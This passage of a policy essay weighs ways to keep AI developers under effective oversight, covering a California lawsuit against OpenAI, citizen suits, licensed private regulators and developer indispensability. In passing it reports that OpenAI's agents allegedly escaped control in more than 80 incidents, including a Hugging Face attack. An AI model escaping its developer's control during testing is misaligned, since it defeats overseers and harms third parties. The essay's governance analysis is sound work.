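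Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he also wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the penalty would be about $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth close to $1 trillion. If it counted a million misled Californians separately, the penalty would be $5 billion.

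*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. The court can fairly consider the comparison with other labs, since Anthropic's models have caused incidents too, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people. In early December, three weeks after the suit was filed, no ruling had been reported.

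California says its investigation has already led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control, when it had publicly disclosed only 27. But the complaint also says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, a second overseer with legal powers still knew much less than the company, as the first had.

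States besides California are involved too. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's risks from users, including children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A developer that won over the White House would still have to deal with dozens of attorneys general who answer to voters in their own states. Some of them may sue mainly to win votes, but they have to prove their claims in open court. But Congress could override the states' powers by law, so a company with enough influence there might remove many overseers at once.

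### Giving outside groups information and the right to sue

Public authorities can all lose interest in the same problem. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group to dealings between regulators and companies. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right to bring a case. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a captured group could lose its place.

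Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, give a related reason to involve outsiders. In their model, a regulator may come to identify with the industry, but advocacy groups, or watchdogs, can challenge a proposed rule at a public hearing. How much freedom the regulator should have depends partly on how effective the watchdogs are.

Outside groups need access to information as much as they need the right to sue. Suppose a regulator acts on 60 per cent of the problems it sees. If an outside group sees the same problems and sues over 30 per cent of those the regulator ignores, the share that leads to action rises to 72 per cent. If the group sees only a third of the problems and sues at the same rate, the share rises to 64 per cent. Commenting publicly on proposed rules does not give groups the regulator's evidence or a way to make the regulator act.

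The Clean Water Act of 1972 is a partial version of this design in American law. It lets citizens sue polluters when the authorities haven't acted, and lets courts order the losing side to pay legal costs. That eases the problem Stigler described, in which each member of the public loses too little to make opposing an industry worth the expense. Polluters also have to report what they discharge, so citizens can often prove their case from a company's own figures.

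AI would be a harder case. A group suing in federal court generally has to show that someone has suffered a concrete injury or soon will. Hugging Face could show this, but a group worried that a model might help someone make a biological weapon probably couldn't until it was too late. The evidence may also be dangerous to share. Congress could let a few vetted groups read it in confidence, but the government would then decide who got access, and a group that feared losing access might become less critical.

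Groups can also take money from AI developers. Anthropic, for example, has given millions of dollars to a non-profit that supports stricter AI rules. A developer could therefore end up paying for a lawsuit against its rival. This might not matter if the accusation were true, but a court or regulator would need to know who was paying. Requiring groups to disclose their donors would help, as would funding them from the same levy that would pay the auditors.

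### Licensing private regulators

Another plan would let private organisations do most of the regulating. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each of which would set its own safety standards and audit developers about once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that met their chosen body's standards would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused their models. Developers would lose this protection if they were reckless or deceitful.

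Ball worries about who would influence a single agency, and also expects it to be short of money and slow to adopt new technology. Private bodies could pay more for experts, try different methods and use AI in their inspections. If one relied too heavily on a developer's account of what was practical, another could show that a stricter standard worked. To keep these bodies independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many employees come from the industry, and keeping people who recently worked in it off the boards.

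#### Would developers choose the most lenient regulator?

Evidence from banking gives some reason to think that developers would favour lenient regulators. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its supervisors were. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and all of that regulator's clients would then lose their legal protection. This would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

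This threat is weaker when there are fewer developers. Suppose a lenient regulator saves each client $50 million a year, losing the legal protection would cost each client $1 billion, and each client has a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster that leads to the regulator losing its licence. With six clients, the regulator has about an 11 per cent chance of losing its licence each year, so each client's expected loss is about $114 million, which is more than leniency saves. With two clients, the chance is about 4 per cent and the expected loss is about $40 million, which is less than leniency saves.

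Those figures depend on the commission carrying out its threat. If all six developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose the whole frontier industry to lawsuits and leave it without a private regulator. The commission might decide those consequences were too severe. Developers that expected it to back down would have a reason to choose the same lenient regulator, which is the opposite of what Ball intends.

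The commission could limit how many developers one regulator may certify. But if six developers were divided among three regulators, each regulator would depend on fees from just two clients. Paying regulators from a central pool would reduce this dependence, though a regulator could still fear having no one left to regulate. The plan would probably work better in an industry with dozens of developers than in one with three.

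The legal protection also applies only when customers misuse a model, not when a developer's own system escapes during testing. This limit is sensible, and it means Ball's plan wouldn't have protected OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face attack. But a developer whose greatest risks come from internal models would gain less by joining. It could also refuse to join if the private bodies' standards became too strict, so those bodies might never set standards whose burden exceeded the benefit of the legal protection.

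### What better overseers can't fix

The designs could be combined. For example, a central pool could pay evaluators whose reports go to a federal agency, a state attorney general and a vetted public-interest group, any of which could bring a case. A developer would find it much harder to influence all of them than to influence one auditor or regulator.

| Design | What becomes harder | What remains possible |
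|---|---|---|
| Auditors assigned and paid from a central pool | Buying a kind report with fees or future work | Refusing access, or influencing whoever runs the pool |
| Several overseers with separate powers | Winning over one agency and escaping action | Persuading legislators to weaken all of them |
| Outside groups with evidence and the right to sue | Making quiet deals with a regulator | Hiding evidence, or influencing a group through its donors |
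| Licensed private regulators | Controlling the only source of official expertise | Choosing a lenient regulator, or refusing to join |

None of these designs limits campaign donations, and legislators who can create an overseer can also abolish it. Dividing power gives some protection from politicians who want to control a developer, but only if the overseers don't all answer to the same person. Splitting the Super Intelligence Force's work among several federal agencies would give little protection if the president could dismiss all their leaders. A state attorney general or an independent court is a better check.

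A developer's indispensability is the largest remaining problem because it would persist even if everyone were honest and well informed. If these reforms raised the chance of seeing a problem and the chance of deciding to act to 90 per cent each, but the overseer still had only a 10 per cent chance of being able to impose a meaningful penalty, the chance of any consequence would be about 8 per cent. A suspension would also harm the public as much as it would have before the reforms. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a textile plant's power because customers could buy cloth from many other plants. An AI regulator can be equally strict only if customers can switch and other developers have the capacity to serve them.
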